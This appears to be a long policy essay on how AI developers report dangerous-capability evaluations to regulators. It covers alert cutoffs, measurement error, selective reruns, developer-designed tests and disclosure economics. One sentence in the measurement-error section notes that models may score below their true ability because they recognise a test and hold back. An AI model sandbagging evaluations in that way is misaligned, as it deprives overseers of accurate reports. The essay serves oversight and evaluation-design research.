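A regulator can also set the alert cutoff by how much warning it needs. If it takes R months to write a rule or build a team of testers, and the doubling time is T months, the cutoff has to be at or below 2^(−R/T) of the danger level. For six months' warning, that is about 35% if the doubling time is four months and 12.5% if it is two. A cutoff that was early enough at first can therefore become too late when growth speeds up, and a regulator that receives only labels can't detect the speedup.

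The formula works only with a score that has no upper limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. A percentage cannot keep doubling, but it can be converted to odds. GPT-5's 27% becomes odds of 0.37 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76% becomes odds of 3.2, which is about three doublings in three months. GPT-5.3-Codex then did not improve on its predecessor on the same kind of exercise. When growth is this uneven, the formula gives an average at best, and a cautious regulator would want an alert cutoff well below the formula's.

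### How a model can skip the alert

The formula also assumes that someone measures the score continuously. In practice, developers test particular versions and often report only on the ones they release.

If scores double every three months and a new model comes out every six months, each model scores four times as high as the last. With an alert cutoff of 50 and a danger level of 100, the alert band is only one doubling wide. Models that score 15, 60 and 240 set off the alert with the second release, but models that score 10, 40 and 160 skip the alert band, and the labels go straight from "below the alert" to "above the danger level".

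Which of these happens depends on where the first score falls. If every starting point on a scale of doublings is equally likely, a band that covers one of the two doublings between reports will contain a reported score half the time. More generally, if the warning time W is shorter than the gap between reports G, the chance that no reported score falls in the band is 1 − W/G. If W is at least as long as G, a steadily growing model cannot pass through the band between reports. In this example, that requires an alert cutoff of 25 or lower.

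The missed alert matters much less if the regulator has exact scores. A regulator that sees a score of 10 and then 40 can predict, six months before the next model's release, that it will score around 160. This forecast is rough because it relies on only two scores, and growth could stall, but the regulator couldn't make any forecast from two labels that both read "below the alert". The previous section's calculations of lost variance leave out this benefit because they treat each model separately.

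Even when the alert works, it may come late for risks inside the company. If a released model lands in the one-doubling band and the trend holds, the developer's unreleased models will reach the danger level an average of a month and a half later, although the public will not get such a model for six months. This matters for a threshold like OpenAI's Critical, which requires safeguards during development. If the developer tested its internal versions every two months and reported the results to the regulator, scores would grow by only two thirds of a doubling between reports, so at least one version would fall within the band.

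### Alert cutoffs in practice

Google's alert thresholds are the clearest attempt to put this into practice. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro, its successor, was better at cybersecurity but got the same threshold result, according to Google documentation quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

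An alert of this kind provides new information only the first time it is triggered. Gemini 3 Pro had already triggered it, so when Google reported the same finding for Gemini 3.1 Pro, readers learned that the critical level was still ahead, but not how much closer it was. Google also wrote that the model had improved, but this was too little information to estimate a date. Raising the alert threshold at that point, as Google's policy sometimes allows, can restore a useful signal, but it shortens the warning. With a doubling time of four months, moving the alert from one half to three quarters of the danger level cuts the warning from four months to about seven weeks.

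Google's "tracked" levels work as a second, lower cutoff in the areas they cover, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses the model against both cutoffs. An outside critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the two levels for biological and similar weapons differ only in that one refers to "significant" harm and the other to "severe" harm, and that Google does not explain how to tell them apart. Outsiders cannot rely on the lower cutoff for a warning if they cannot tell when a model has passed it.

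OpenAI applied the High safeguards as soon as a model passed its "canary thresholds", the test scores that GPT-5.3-Codex passed in February, so these thresholds gave a margin of safety but no advance notice. Likewise, the August announcement about Astra came 25 days before the Critical rating but concerned a model that already existed. There was no label between High and Critical that an earlier model could have triggered.

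OpenAI's most useful early notice came in plain-language forecasts by people who had seen the scores. On 10 December 2025, eight weeks before one of its models reached the High threshold, the company wrote that it was planning as though each new model could do so. In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI also predicted that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future".

OpenAI's biology results for Astra come closer to what a regulator would need to make its own forecast, because the system card gives thresholds as well as scores. Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all four current tests for Critical capability. On a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell will assemble, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600. On another, about how mutations affect a human protein, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, a third of the way to the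 threshold of 0.60. Reporting only "below Critical" would have hidden both the lack of progress on the first test and the improvement on the second. The distances to the thresholds are rough, since OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says they are difficult to set.

### When companies redraw their own cutoffs

All of this assumes that the cutoffs stay fixed, but in most cases the company that has to obey a cutoff can also change it.

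OpenAI had dropped its Low and Medium levels four months before it released GPT-5, so the whole rise from 27% to 76% took place inside one band. OpenAI said it did not use those levels in its operations, which is a good reason to drop them if nobody else acts on the labels. But a government may want to act well before a model reaches High, for example by hiring testers or warning hospitals to update their software, and a lower cutoff could help with those decisions. It is hard to say whether the old Medium level would have helped here, because a cutoff shows a change only if the two models fall on different sides of it. OpenAI also continued to publish scores, which made up for much of the loss, but readers depend on those scores more when there are fewer levels.

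Definitions can also shift without a formal change of policy. OpenAI's system cards define a High model as one that removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them. Its December 2025 post describes a High model as one that can develop new exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions. Assisting with an attack is easier than automating one, so a model could be High under the second wording but not the first. The difference probably did not matter for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, since Irregular thought it would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help, but it could matter for a model closer to the threshold.

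Changing the tests can move a cutoff even if its definition stays the same. OpenAI dropped trivial tasks from its capture-the-flag set in July 2025, expanded Cyber Range from two scenarios to five in August, and added four more in November, when it also changed the scoring. By the time it tested Astra, it had retired the capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench because models were scoring too close to the maximum. Each change had a sensible purpose, but the same model scores lower on a harder test, so unless the company also lowers the passing score, a model must be more capable to count as dangerous.

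The companies' general defence is that fixed cutoffs go out of date. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that people keep finding new security flaws and patching old ones, and that an ability that is advanced today may become a routine part of cyber defence. Google published four versions of its policy between May 2024 and April 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) said one set of changes sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Anthropic has gone further by moving away from preset levels.

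Critics see a retreat. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* covered a report that found the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Both views can be right, since a cutoff can be out of date and its replacement too lenient. But not all of OpenAI's decisions have favoured the company. It took on extra duties when it treated models as High or possibly Critical because it could not rule those levels out.

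A regulator with the scores can judge each revision by applying the old and new cutoffs to the same models and counting how many change labels. With only the labels, it cannot tell whether a model's label improved because the model is safer or because the cutoff was loosened. When the tests change too, the old and new scores can be compared only if at least one model is run on both versions. OpenAI did part of this in September by running Sol and Astra on the same new tests. It also noted that it had changed the scoring of one of those tests since Sol's system card, which slightly raised the results. Anyone who compared the two system cards directly would therefore have overestimated Astra's improvement over Sol.

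## Measurement error and repeated testing near a cutoff

A test score is an estimate, and near a cutoff a small error can produce the wrong label. Suppose the capability threshold is 80 and a model with a true hazard score of 82 scores 78 on the test. A regulator that receives the score is misinformed by 4 points, but one that receives only "below the threshold" will wrongly believe that the model does not need stronger safeguards. The same error would not have changed the label of a model with a true score of 50.

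### The chance of a wrong label

The risk depends on the score's standard error, σ. For questions with right or wrong answers, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula σ = √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the measured score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, or about 8 points here.

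If the errors follow a bell curve with standard error σ, a model at distance d from the cutoff gets the wrong label with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ = 4, that probability is 31% for a model 2 points from the cutoff, 16% at 4 points and 2% at 8 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, and at 2 points from the cutoff it reduces the probability only from 31% to 16%.

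If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a single cutoff mislabels about 3% of models. The four cutoffs of a five-band scale mislabel about 13%, though nearly always by one band. These averages understate the error rate if many models score close to a cutoff, which is likely for hazard scores because developers benefit from scoring just below one.

The simple formula can also make a test look more precise than it is, because it assumes that the questions are unrelated. Many tests ask several questions about the same passage or experiment, and a model that misunderstands one question will often get the others wrong too. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for these groups of questions, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. If a hazard test's real standard error were 12 points instead of 4, a model 2 points from the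 cutoff would get the wrong label 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Running the test again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. A developer can exploit this by repeating a test and reporting the most favourable result. Suppose it runs the test five times, with independent errors, and reports only the lowest hazard score. The model with a true score of 82 then gets the correct label only if all five results are above 80. The chance of that is 0.69⁵, or 16%, so the chance of the wrong label rises from 31% to 84%. With a safeguard score, the developer would gain just as much by reporting the highest result.

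The 84% figure holds only if each run uses new questions. If the developer reuses questions, part of the error repeats, because a set that happens to suit the model badly will lower its score every time. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, using 16 models and 99 programming problems. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, only about a quarter of the variance in a single-run score came from randomness between runs, and the rest came from the choice of problems.

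The next table applies that split to the model at 82, keeping the total standard error of a single run at 4 points.

| What the developer reports | Chance of the wrong label, new questions each run | Chance of the wrong label, same questions each run |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 31% | 31% |
| The lowest of five runs | 84% | 54% |
| The average of five runs | 13% | 29% |

Reusing the same questions makes selective reporting less effective, but it also means that honest repetition adds little precision. Zhou and colleagues calculated that even unlimited reruns would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. They could not reliably separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking. They ran the models at a fairly low randomness setting, and higher settings could give a developer a wider range of scores to choose from.

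Random variation also differs between tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-language models, gives results from three runs of each test. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point between runs, but on the noisiest test the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2. A developer could gain a lot by picking the best run of that test, but very little by doing so on most others.

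Developers often have good reasons to repeat a test, such as a server failure or a mistake in the instructions. They also test many versions of a model with different prompts and tools, and each combination is another chance at a favourable score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They note that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark of general capabilities. They warn that similar practices might arise in safety testing, but do not report a case of this.

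### Extra samples in US water systems

Drinking water provides better evidence of how regulated organisations use repeated tests. US water systems test their own water for coliform bacteria, a sign of possible contamination. Under the federal rule that applied until March 2016 (reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller), a system that took at least 40 samples in a month could have no more than 5% positive, and a system that took fewer could have no more than one positive.

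A system with three positives in 40 samples was over the limit, at 7.5%. If it took another 20 samples and all were clean, it had three positives in 60, which is exactly 5%, and avoided a violation without any change in its water. A smaller system with two positives in 30 samples could do the same if it took ten more and all were clean, because it would then move to the percentage limit and finish at 5%.

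Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009), in *Sampling out*, looked for this behaviour in monthly data on more than 500 Massachusetts water systems from 1993 to 2003. They found that the systems most likely to avoid a violation by taking extra samples were also the most likely to take them. If every system had taken only the legally required number of samples, there would have been a significant number of additional violations.

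*Beyond Violations* (Poli, Couleau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the extra sampling was concentrated in months when a system had already found contamination. A careful operator might also take more samples after a bad result, so the timing alone does not prove evasion. The extra sampling was also most common where it was most likely to prevent a violation, which is stronger evidence of evasion.

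Poli and colleagues found a similar but more ambiguous pattern in Brazil, which also has a 5% limit. They studied 5,565 municipalities from 2010 to 2022. About 45% of those that reported took more samples than required, and these municipalities recorded fewer violations than those that took exactly the required number. The extra samples may have diluted bad results, but these municipalities may also have had cleaner water. Brazilian law also requires more samples after a positive one, which further complicates the comparison.

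Under a later US rule, the EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2013), several positive coliform samples no longer count as a monthly violation. Instead, the water system has to look for the problem and correct it. This lowers the penalty for a bad result, so systems have less to gain by avoiding one.

AI developers could hide repeated tests more easily than the water systems could. The Massachusetts systems offset their bad samples with good ones but left a record of how many they had taken, which let the researchers study them. If a developer leaves unfavourable runs out of its disclosure, outsiders cannot tell how many runs it did.

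### Registering runs and reporting intervals

Requiring developers to report every run would prevent them from picking the best one, but they could still choose when to stop. Suppose a developer uses new questions for each run and reports the average of all its runs. It stops as soon as the average drops below 80, or after five runs if that never happens. The model at 82 then gets the wrong label 44% of the time, compared with 13% if the developer always completes five runs. The water systems could do something similar, since they knew their early results when they decided whether to take more samples.

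The developer therefore needs to commit to the number of runs before it sees any results. It can register that number with the regulator, along with the model version, the questions, the tools and the passing score. Afterwards it reports every run, including those that crashed, and explains any that it excluded. This takes little extra work, because the developer already has the results.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers also state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those ranges before the test. In one of their examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger and lead to more testing. Setting the ranges beforehand makes it harder for a developer whose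 model scores 65% to decide afterward that the limit should have been 70%.

Reporting an interval with the score lets the regulator see when a test is too imprecise to show whether the true score is above or below the threshold. With 100 questions, any result between about 72 and 88 has a 95% interval that includes a threshold of 80. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side would take about 1,500 questions. That may be practical for multiple-choice tests but not for realistic hacking exercises, which take much longer to build. OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench, for example, had only 34 challenges.

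A regulator can also allow for error by lowering the score at which a model needs safeguards. With a standard error of 4 points, a threshold of about 73 would miss a model whose true score is 80 only 5% of the time. If the developer could choose the lowest of five independent runs, the threshold would have to be about 71 to give the same protection. Lowering the threshold also causes more false alarms. With a threshold of about 73, a model whose true score is 76 would trigger safeguards about 74% of the time.

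Companies have reported uncertainty inconsistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on three models from spring 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used some version of the same virology test, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its results. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments until March 2026 on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. ExecutiveGov reported that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, though the practices are voluntary.

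### Errors that do not average out

Confidence intervals account only for random error. If a test consistently underestimates a model, more runs will make the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose the developer's methods underestimate scores by 5 points, so the model with a true score of 82 averages 77. A single run mislabels it 77% of the time, while the average of five independent runs mislabels it 95% of the time, with a narrower confidence interval.

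One common cause is weak elicitation, where testers don't use the prompts, tools or computing time needed to bring out the model's full ability. It probably explains part of the disagreement between OpenAI and Irregular over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they studied fully described the elicitation. Developers may have security or commercial reasons for leaving out these details, but a regulator needs them to judge whether a low score is due to the model's limits or to poor elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues raise a similar problem with testing models that already have safeguards, because a refusal can look like a lack of ability until someone finds a way around the safeguards.

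A test can also be too easy to separate strong models. On OpenAI's version of the virology test, which required the model to pick a single correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Rerunning the easier version, however many times, would not have revealed this real improvement.

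Models may also score below their true ability because they recognise a test and hold back.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's experience shows how much these problems can affect a company's policy. Its original policy tied safeguards to capability thresholds, and the company hoped that crossing a threshold would also give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February, it wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it. It introduced the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty weakened the argument that other companies or governments should do the same.

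Anthropic's main example of a "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, so the question had been open for nine months.

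Besides measurement, Anthropic's reasons for the change included a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the policy's higher requirements alone. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do, how they might cause harm and which protections are in place, then assesses the overall risk. It can therefore describe a doubtful case without classifying it as above or below a cutoff.

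In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have obliged it to adopt very expensive protections or even pause development. That incentive is most dangerous in the zone of ambiguity, where a company can reach the convenient conclusion without ignoring clear evidence. Reducing the consequences of declaring that a threshold has been passed makes it easier to report honestly, much as the EPA's change did for water systems.

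However, a worrying report now has weaker consequences, because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding comparable reports. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had understood the pause commitment as binding, although the old policy had an escape clause. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

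Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but became more favourable after studying the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also value that the Risk Reports cover some internal models, and note that the company kept its existing protections.

Ambiguous measurements are a good reason to replace a bare label with a fuller report, but they do not by themselves justify dropping the pause. A company could instead pause whenever it cannot show that the risk is low. Anthropic's main argument against doing so is that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead. Someone can accept what Anthropic says about the tests and still reject that argument.

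### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards as a precaution, and OpenAI applied the protections for its High label to GPT-5.3-Codex, because neither company could show that its model was safe enough to go without them. Applying safeguards in such cases removes much of the benefit of ambiguity, since a developer must produce good evidence to avoid them. It also protects the public while slower studies continue.

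However, a model may be labelled "cannot rule out" either because it did well on a demanding test or because the developer had only a poor test. Suppose models' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 80. Developers apply the label to any model that scores above an alarm level, set so that a model exactly at the threshold is missed 5% of the time. With a standard error of 4 points, about a quarter of the labelled models are below the threshold. With a standard error of 8 points, about 40% are. The regulator cannot tell from the label how large the standard error was.

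If a company gives uncertain and confirmed cases the same label, the regulator won't see when an uncertain case is confirmed. A model that a developer narrowly fails to show is safe and a much stronger successor that clearly exceeds the threshold could both be labeled High. Both may need the same safeguards, but a government might want to fund more tests in the first case and warn hospitals or power companies in the second. Developers may also have little reason to resolve the uncertainty once they have paid for the safeguards, because further testing costs money and could reveal that they need more.

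Separate labels for "not ruled out" and "confirmed" would solve part of this problem. OpenAI made this distinction in its announcements about Astra. The "not ruled out" label would be more useful if the developer also reported which test left the question open, what result would settle it and when that result is due. In all three reports, Reed and colleagues found no concrete account of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Without such an account, a model can remain "not ruled out" until its successor replaces it, and the regulator may never learn whether the model had passed the threshold.

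## Reports a developer designs or cannot prove

A label such as "not ruled out" helps a regulator only if the regulator can believe the developer that applied it. Developers usually want lighter rules than regulators do, so they have a reason to slant their reports. How much the regulator still learns depends on whether it can check a claim, whether the developer may stay silent, and who designed the test.

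### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and the reader cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when an expert's interests partly conflict with a decision-maker's, the expert's cheap talk in effect reports only which of several intervals the true value lies in, however many messages are available.

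In the standard example, all hazard scores from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the true score, and its loss is the square of any mismatch. The developer also wants stricter rules for more dangerous models, but its ideal level is lower than the regulator's by a fixed amount b, called the bias.

Exact numbers soon stop being believable. Suppose the bias is 0.05, or 5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the regulator believes every number. The developer of Heron, whose true score is 62, would report 57 to get the rules it prefers. A regulator that expects this adds 5 points back, so the developer reports 52, and so on. Broad bands avoid the problem because a developer must report a whole band lower to understate its score, which may lead to rules further from its ideal than an honest report would.

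With a bias of 0.05, the developer can credibly use up to three bands, which run from 0 to 53, 53 to 87 and 87 to 100. The regulator acts on the midpoint of the reported band, which is about 27, 70 or 93. A developer whose model scores 90 would like the regulator to act on 85. That is closer to 93 than to 70, so the developer reports the top band. At a score of 87, it is indifferent between reporting the middle band and the top one.

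This indifference determines where all the cutoffs have to be. It makes each band wider than the next one up by 4b, or 20 points here. If the narrowest of N bands has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must equal 1. The narrowest band can have a positive width only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) also gives the regulator's mean squared error, which is 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3 when there are at least two bands. The next table uses both formulas.

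| Bias | Most bands possible | Cutoffs for a hazard score | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26, 49, 67, 81, 91 and 98 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53 and 87 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 70 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

A regulator may therefore learn no more from an exact number that nobody can check than from a coarse label. If Heron's developer reports 57.3%, an official who knows that the bias is 0.05 should read this as "between 53 and 87". Another decimal place would add nothing, but a way to check the score could help a lot. The bands are narrowest at the dangerous end of the scale, because a developer has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its model is. The pattern is reversed for safeguard scores, where reports of weak protection are the most precise.

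These are upper limits, because officials might also ignore everything developers tell them, which would leave developers no reason to say anything informative. Jain and Roy expect the two sides to settle on the largest possible number of bands, since both do better that way.

The example also requires the company and the regulator to share some interests. A company that fears lawsuits, or a break-in by its own model, may want stricter controls on a more dangerous model. A company that wants approval whatever the danger would always send the most favourable message, so the regulator would learn nothing from it. Sobel (2007) points out in *Cheap Talk* that the same problem rules out cheap talk about quality when every seller wants the same response from the buyer.

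A report that covers two subjects is a partial exception. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale, but can still credibly tell the buyer which good is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer might credibly tell officials whether its model is more dangerous in biology or in cybersecurity, even if they would not believe its score for either. But this works only if the developer has no preference between the two answers. If biology safeguards cost more, it will be tempted to name cybersecurity, and Wolitzky questions how well such results hold up when the sender has even a slight preference.

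The bias can also change with events. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who always wants a larger factory than headquarters does, and the gap widens when demand is strong. In their main example, she can credibly distinguish five levels of local readiness after news of weak demand, but cannot credibly distinguish any after news of strong demand. A developer's assurances may likewise be less informative when a rival is about to release a model and a delay would be expensive.

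In practice, a false report usually carries some penalty for the company. Employees may object to a figure that contradicts internal records, and a court may later punish the company. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies senders who face a penalty when their report departs from a private reference point, such as an internal score. Even a small penalty can make almost full revelation possible. The senders exaggerate heavily, but readers can work out the truth from their figures. When the interests of senders and readers differ moderately, a label combined with a number tied to internal records works better than either alone. When their interests are very close, labels alone work better. An unverified score in a system card may therefore be more informative than the table suggests, if misreporting it would carry a penalty.

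*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that a little noise in the channel can improve communication. With a bias of 0.1, garbling one message in 126 allows three bands instead of two and reduces the reader's error by about 3%. An official who allows for garbling reacts less harshly to an admission of danger, so developers are more willing to make one. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) shows that when the decision-maker has many options and knows little about them, the expert can get exactly the outcome it prefers. A regulator that depends on a developer to explain which safeguards work could be in the same position as that decision-maker.

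### Results a developer can prove or withhold

Suppose the regulator can check any score it receives but cannot force a developer to submit one. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) with starting this line of research, in which people can withhold information but not lie. Grossman and Milgrom concluded that voluntary disclosure can reveal everything.

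Suppose five developers have models with hazard scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The regulator knows this list but not which developer has which score. If all five stay silent, it assumes the average, 50, for each. The developers with scores of 10 and 30 can do better by proving their scores, so they disclose. The regulator then knows that the remaining three models average 70, which gives the developer with a score of 50 a reason to disclose. The last two average 80, so the developer with a score of 70 also discloses. The last developer's silence then reveals that its model scores 90. Economists call this unravelling.

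Voluntary bands can unravel in the same way. Suppose Heron's developer can prove that its model scored 62 but shows only that the score is below 80. Developers with much lower scores would rather prove them, so the regulator should suspect that a model described only as "below 80" scored close to 80. Heron's developer would then do better to prove the exact score. A coarse label can last if the certifier issues nothing finer, or if developers have an accepted reason to withhold details, such as security.

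Unravelling also requires that developers can prove good news. Sobel shows that it follows if senders can prove that their quality is at least as high as it really is, but not if they can prove only that it is no higher. Good news is difficult to prove for AI models. A successful attack proves that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a failed one may only reflect weak elicitation. Testers can likewise demonstrate a weakness in safeguards but can't easily show that none exist.

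Even if developers can fully prove their scores, disclosure may stop partway if it has a drawback, such as a leaked trade secret or the fee for a certificate. In the example, suppose this drawback is as bad for a developer as a 12-point increase in the regulator's estimate. When only the models with scores of 70 and 90 are left, the regulator assumes 80 for both. Disclosing the score of 70 would lower the estimate for that model by only 10 points, so its developer stays silent.

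*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that higher costs need not reduce disclosure if readers interpret reports with some error. A careful reader who knows a report is noisy partly discounts it and assumes the model is closer to average. Suppose nearly every developer discloses and readers discount reports by half. If a developer discloses that its model is 40 points worse than average, readers will on average rate it about 20 points worse. If it stays silent, they will assume its model is among the very worst, at least 40 points below average. Disclosing therefore improves its rating by at least 20 points. For a model 80 points worse than average, the gain would be at least 40 points.

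In the model, which deals with firms and investors, all firms may disclose even when disclosure is costly. If the cost is too high, there are generally two possible outcomes, one with a lot of disclosure and one with little. When disclosure is common, a higher cost goes with even more of it, because only the firms with the worst news find silence worthwhile. A higher cost reduces disclosure when it is rare, as it usually does. So a regulator can't assume that making reporting cheaper will bring in more reports unless it knows which situation it is in.

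Silence is also less suspicious if some developers have nothing to report. Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, traces this explanation to Dye (1985) and to Jung and Kwon (1988). Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a share q of developers never ran the test, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous their models are. The others can hide bad results by pretending that they did not run it either. They withhold any score above a cutoff c, where c is also the regulator's best guess about a silent developer's model. Setting c equal to the average score of all the silent developers' models gives

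c = 100/(1 + √q).

If half the developers did not run the test, those that did hide scores above 59, including Heron's. If only a tenth did not run it, the cutoff rises to 76, and 24% of the developers that ran the test still hide their scores. Even if only 1% did not run it, about 9% of those that did hide theirs. A rule requiring developers to state which tests they ran would remove this excuse, even if it didn't require them to publish any scores.

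Unravelling can still fail if the official reading the disclosures infers nothing from silence. That official would go on assuming a score of 50 for silent developers, and the developers with scores of 70 and 90 would never have to disclose. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, compare readers who consider why they were shown certain facts with readers who take the selection at face value. They find that a way of selecting facts that is ideal for the first group can serve the second arbitrarily badly, even when the person choosing the facts wants to help. A regulator that wants unravelling to work could announce in advance that it will treat a missing result as a bad one.

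### Tests that the developer designs

A developer may also decide what the test can reveal before running it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example, in which a prosecutor designs an investigation to persuade a judge. To apply its numbers to AI, suppose that 30 of every 100 models are safe. The regulator gains equally from approving a safe model and from rejecting an unsafe one, so it approves a model if it thinks the model is at least 50% likely to be safe.

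Without a test, the regulator rejects every model, and with an accurate test it would approve the 30 safe ones. The developer can get more models approved with a test that passes all 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 models that pass are safe, which is just enough for the regulator to approve them. The 40 that fail are all unsafe, so it rejects them. The regulator approves twice as many models as it would with an accurate test, even though it knows exactly how the test works and the developer reports every result honestly.

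The developer cannot get any more unsafe models approved. If the test passed one more, a passing model would be less than 50% likely to be safe, and the regulator would reject every model that passed. The test also doesn't make the regulator right more often. Rejecting every model would be right in 70 cases out of 100, and following the test is also right in 70, counting the 40 models that fail and the 30 safe models that pass.

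To see what this means for bands, suppose a hazard score ranks the 100 models perfectly and the 30 with the lowest scores are the safe ones.

| Who draws the cutoffs, and where | Models approved | Unsafe models approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no report) | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Developer, after the 60th model | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Developer, after the 60th and 80th models | 60 | 30 | 70 |
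| Regulator, after the 30th model | 30 | 0 | 100 |

A pass-fail label can be worthless or perfect, depending on who sets the cutoff. Letting the developer add a third band does not help, because the developer can place the new cutoff among models the regulator would reject anyway. A rule that requires "at least three risk levels" but lets the company set the boundaries could fail for the same reason.

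If the regulator cannot choose the cutoff, it can still demand stronger evidence. If it approves a group of models only when at least 75% are safe, the developer's best test passes the 30 safe models and only 10 unsafe ones, and the regulator makes 90 correct decisions. But the regulator has to stick to its rule even when a group is 60% safe and approving it would be better. A developer that expects the regulator to give in will design its test for the lower standard.

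### How well this describes AI testing

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result assumes that the developer commits to a test before it knows the answer, and then reports whatever the test shows. AI companies do this only in part. OpenAI, for example, sets its indicative thresholds in advance but can ask for more work after seeing the scores. Wolitzky considers the commitment assumption inappropriate in many settings.

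*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives an example of partial commitment, in which a central bank usually issues the report that its official procedure produces, but a political leader sometimes secretly chooses the message. If a developer can likewise override its test 20% of the time, and always reports a pass when it does, the official test must pass only two in seven unsafe models, instead of three in seven, for the regulator to keep trusting a pass. The regulator still approves 60 models. If the developer can override the test more than about 43% of the time, even a perfect official test cannot make a pass convincing, and the regulator approves nothing.

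Developers can therefore benefit from giving up some control over their results. *Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2025) lists contracts, institutions and reputation among the ways to make such a commitment credible. For example, METR has the right to disclose whether Anthropic's redactions affected its findings. This right makes a favourable review more believable, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing which questions the reviewer examines.

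In theory, commitment should make reports more informative when nobody can verify the claims, and less informative when the claims are verifiable (Frechette 2017). If developers can prove their scores and everyone knows they have them, unravelling already reveals everything. Letting a developer commit to a coarse report in advance would then allow it to hide results from the regulator that it would otherwise have had to disclose.

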